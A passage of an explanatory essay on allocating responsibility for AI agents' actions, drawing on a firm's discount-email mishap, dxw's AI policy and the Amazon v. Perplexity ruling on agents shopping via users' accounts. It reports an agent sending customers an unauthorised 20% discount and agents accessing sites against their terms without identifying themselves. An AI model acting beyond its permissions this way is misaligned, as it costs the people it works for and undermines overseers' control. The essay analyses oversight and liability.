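dxw's *AI usage guidance*, updated in November 2026, is equally broad on responsibility but more specific about supervision. Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, are responsible for everything that AI "accesses, produces, and does" on their behalf. They don't have to approve every command, but they must make sensible choices about which ones run automatically.

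Such rules assign responsibility between an organisation and its staff, but they can't reduce a customer's claim. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for what employees do in the course of their work. The firm could not tell the customer to recover the $2,000 from the administrator just because its policy makes the administrator responsible.

### When the user agrees but the service does not

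The discount email went through a mail service that had agreed to allow agents, but an agent that works through a browser may use a website whose owner has not. A user can let an agent use their account, but it is less clear that they can give permission on the site's behalf.

Amazon took this question to court in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a user's account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, that it broke Amazon's terms of service, and that its access violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

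The precedent of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favoured Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users shared their passwords willingly. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this ruling to AI agents before the Amazon case. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

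The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August, mainly because of how the assistant works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out, and it alone communicates with Amazon.

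The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or a company, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Californian claim failed for the same reason, even though California's law defines access more broadly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

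Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on the subject, but the ruling is narrow. The judges were assessing Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, and left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Cooley's lawyers warn that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer. OpenAI's dots have a browser on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI might not get the same protection as Perplexity.

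The ruling is also less favorable to users than to Perplexity. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. The judges read the law narrowly partly because they worried about exposing users to criminal liability. But they added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

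Amazon has since relied on those terms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September despite a further request from Amazon. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

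The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

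Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who sends an agent to their own account is already Amazon's customer. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, since agents bypass the personalised pages it shows to shoppers. Goldman argues that website owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic, but that if every site can set its own barriers by contract, people may break terms they have never read during ordinary browsing.

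The firm can protect itself without resolving this. If its agent orders paper from a site that forbids agents, the site could close the firm's account, and losing a purchasing account may cost more than the discount did. Anthropic also prohibits users from circumventing other platforms' terms, so the firm could lose the agent as well. Somebody should read a site's terms on agents before the agent signs in. The agent shouldn't accept the terms itself, because Cripps' lawyers take the view that this commits the firm to them, including any ban on agents. Similarly, dxw requires a client's approval before staff give AI access to that client's systems.

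### Should the user answer for the agent?

UVM's rule has a sound purpose. The administrator connected the mailbox, knows the customers and sees the agent's work every day. An administrator who faced no consequences for the agent's mistakes would have little reason to narrow its access or read what it sends. The rule is also simple, so a colleague who gets a strange message knows whom to ask.

But blaming people helps only when more care would have prevented the error. Blaming whoever approves an action would have meant blaming all 910 testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's test, and it is hard to believe that so many people were negligent. Some might have read more closely if their jobs had depended on it, but the test did not measure that. Fear of blame could also lead an administrator to refuse harmless actions or hide a mistake. And an employer that can always blame the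 person who approved the action has less reason to pay for better controls.

dxw's approach is fairer because it asks staff to answer for choices they have time to think about, such as which actions run automatically, and doesn't depend on their attention at the fiftieth prompt of the day. Even so, "everything" is too broad, because a sensible permission can still let an error through.

A better test is what each person could have prevented with the controls, information and time they had. The discount email could have gone out in several ways:

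| How the email went out | Who should mainly answer for it inside the firm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator let the agent write to customers, against the firm's rules | The administrator | Following the rule would have prevented it |
| The managing director had allowed replies to customers without sign-off | The managing director | The director chose to let the agent discuss orders with nobody reading |
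| The administrator approved a prompt that read only "Reply to customer about order" | Whoever chose the product and its settings | The prompt left out the discount |
| The administrator approved the full text, including the 20% | The administrator, as for any other slip at work | The facts were on the screen |
| An update replaced the approval prompt with automated review | The account owner, if checking the settings was their job | Nobody asked the administrator |

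The firm probably owes the customer the same amount in every row. The provider may share the blame in the third and last rows, because it designs the prompts and sets the defaults for all its customers. It can't be expected to know what the firm charges, but it can fairly be held responsible for a control that doesn't work as described. Goryachev reports that large customers' legal and procurement teams now ask for audit trails, a way to shut an agent off and advance notice of model changes. A firm of forty people can rarely negotiate such terms, but it can choose a provider that already offers them.

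### What a fair allocation needs

Each agent needs a named owner who can change its permissions and stop it, because someone who can do neither would be blamed for actions they couldn't control. The owner need not be the person who uses the agent most. At the firm, the managing director decides which messages need sign-off, so the director is a better owner than the administrator for the agent's permission to write to customers.

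The firm can apply the table only if it has records of who authorised what. A log of the agent's actions would show that it sent the email at seven, but not who had allowed it to write to customers. The firm also needs to record the date and author of each standing permission and the exact text of any approved message. These records, together with the director's record of changes to the agent's settings, would support a complaint to the provider that a setting had failed.

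Staff should have a duty to report a mistake as soon as they notice it, because a quick report can save money. A business can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. If the administrator sees the agent's email at nine and tells the director, who phones the customer by half past, the firm may owe nothing. If the administrator instead spends two hours wondering whether to admit the mistake, and the customer accepts in that time, the delay could cost the firm $2,000.

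People will report errors quickly only if it is safe. The firm should promise not to discipline anyone who followed the approval rules and reported the error, even if they approved the message that caused it. The promise shouldn't cover anyone who bypassed the rules or concealed what happened. It should also cover anyone who delays a message because they don't have time to read it properly, since otherwise the firm will be rewarding people for approving messages quickly.
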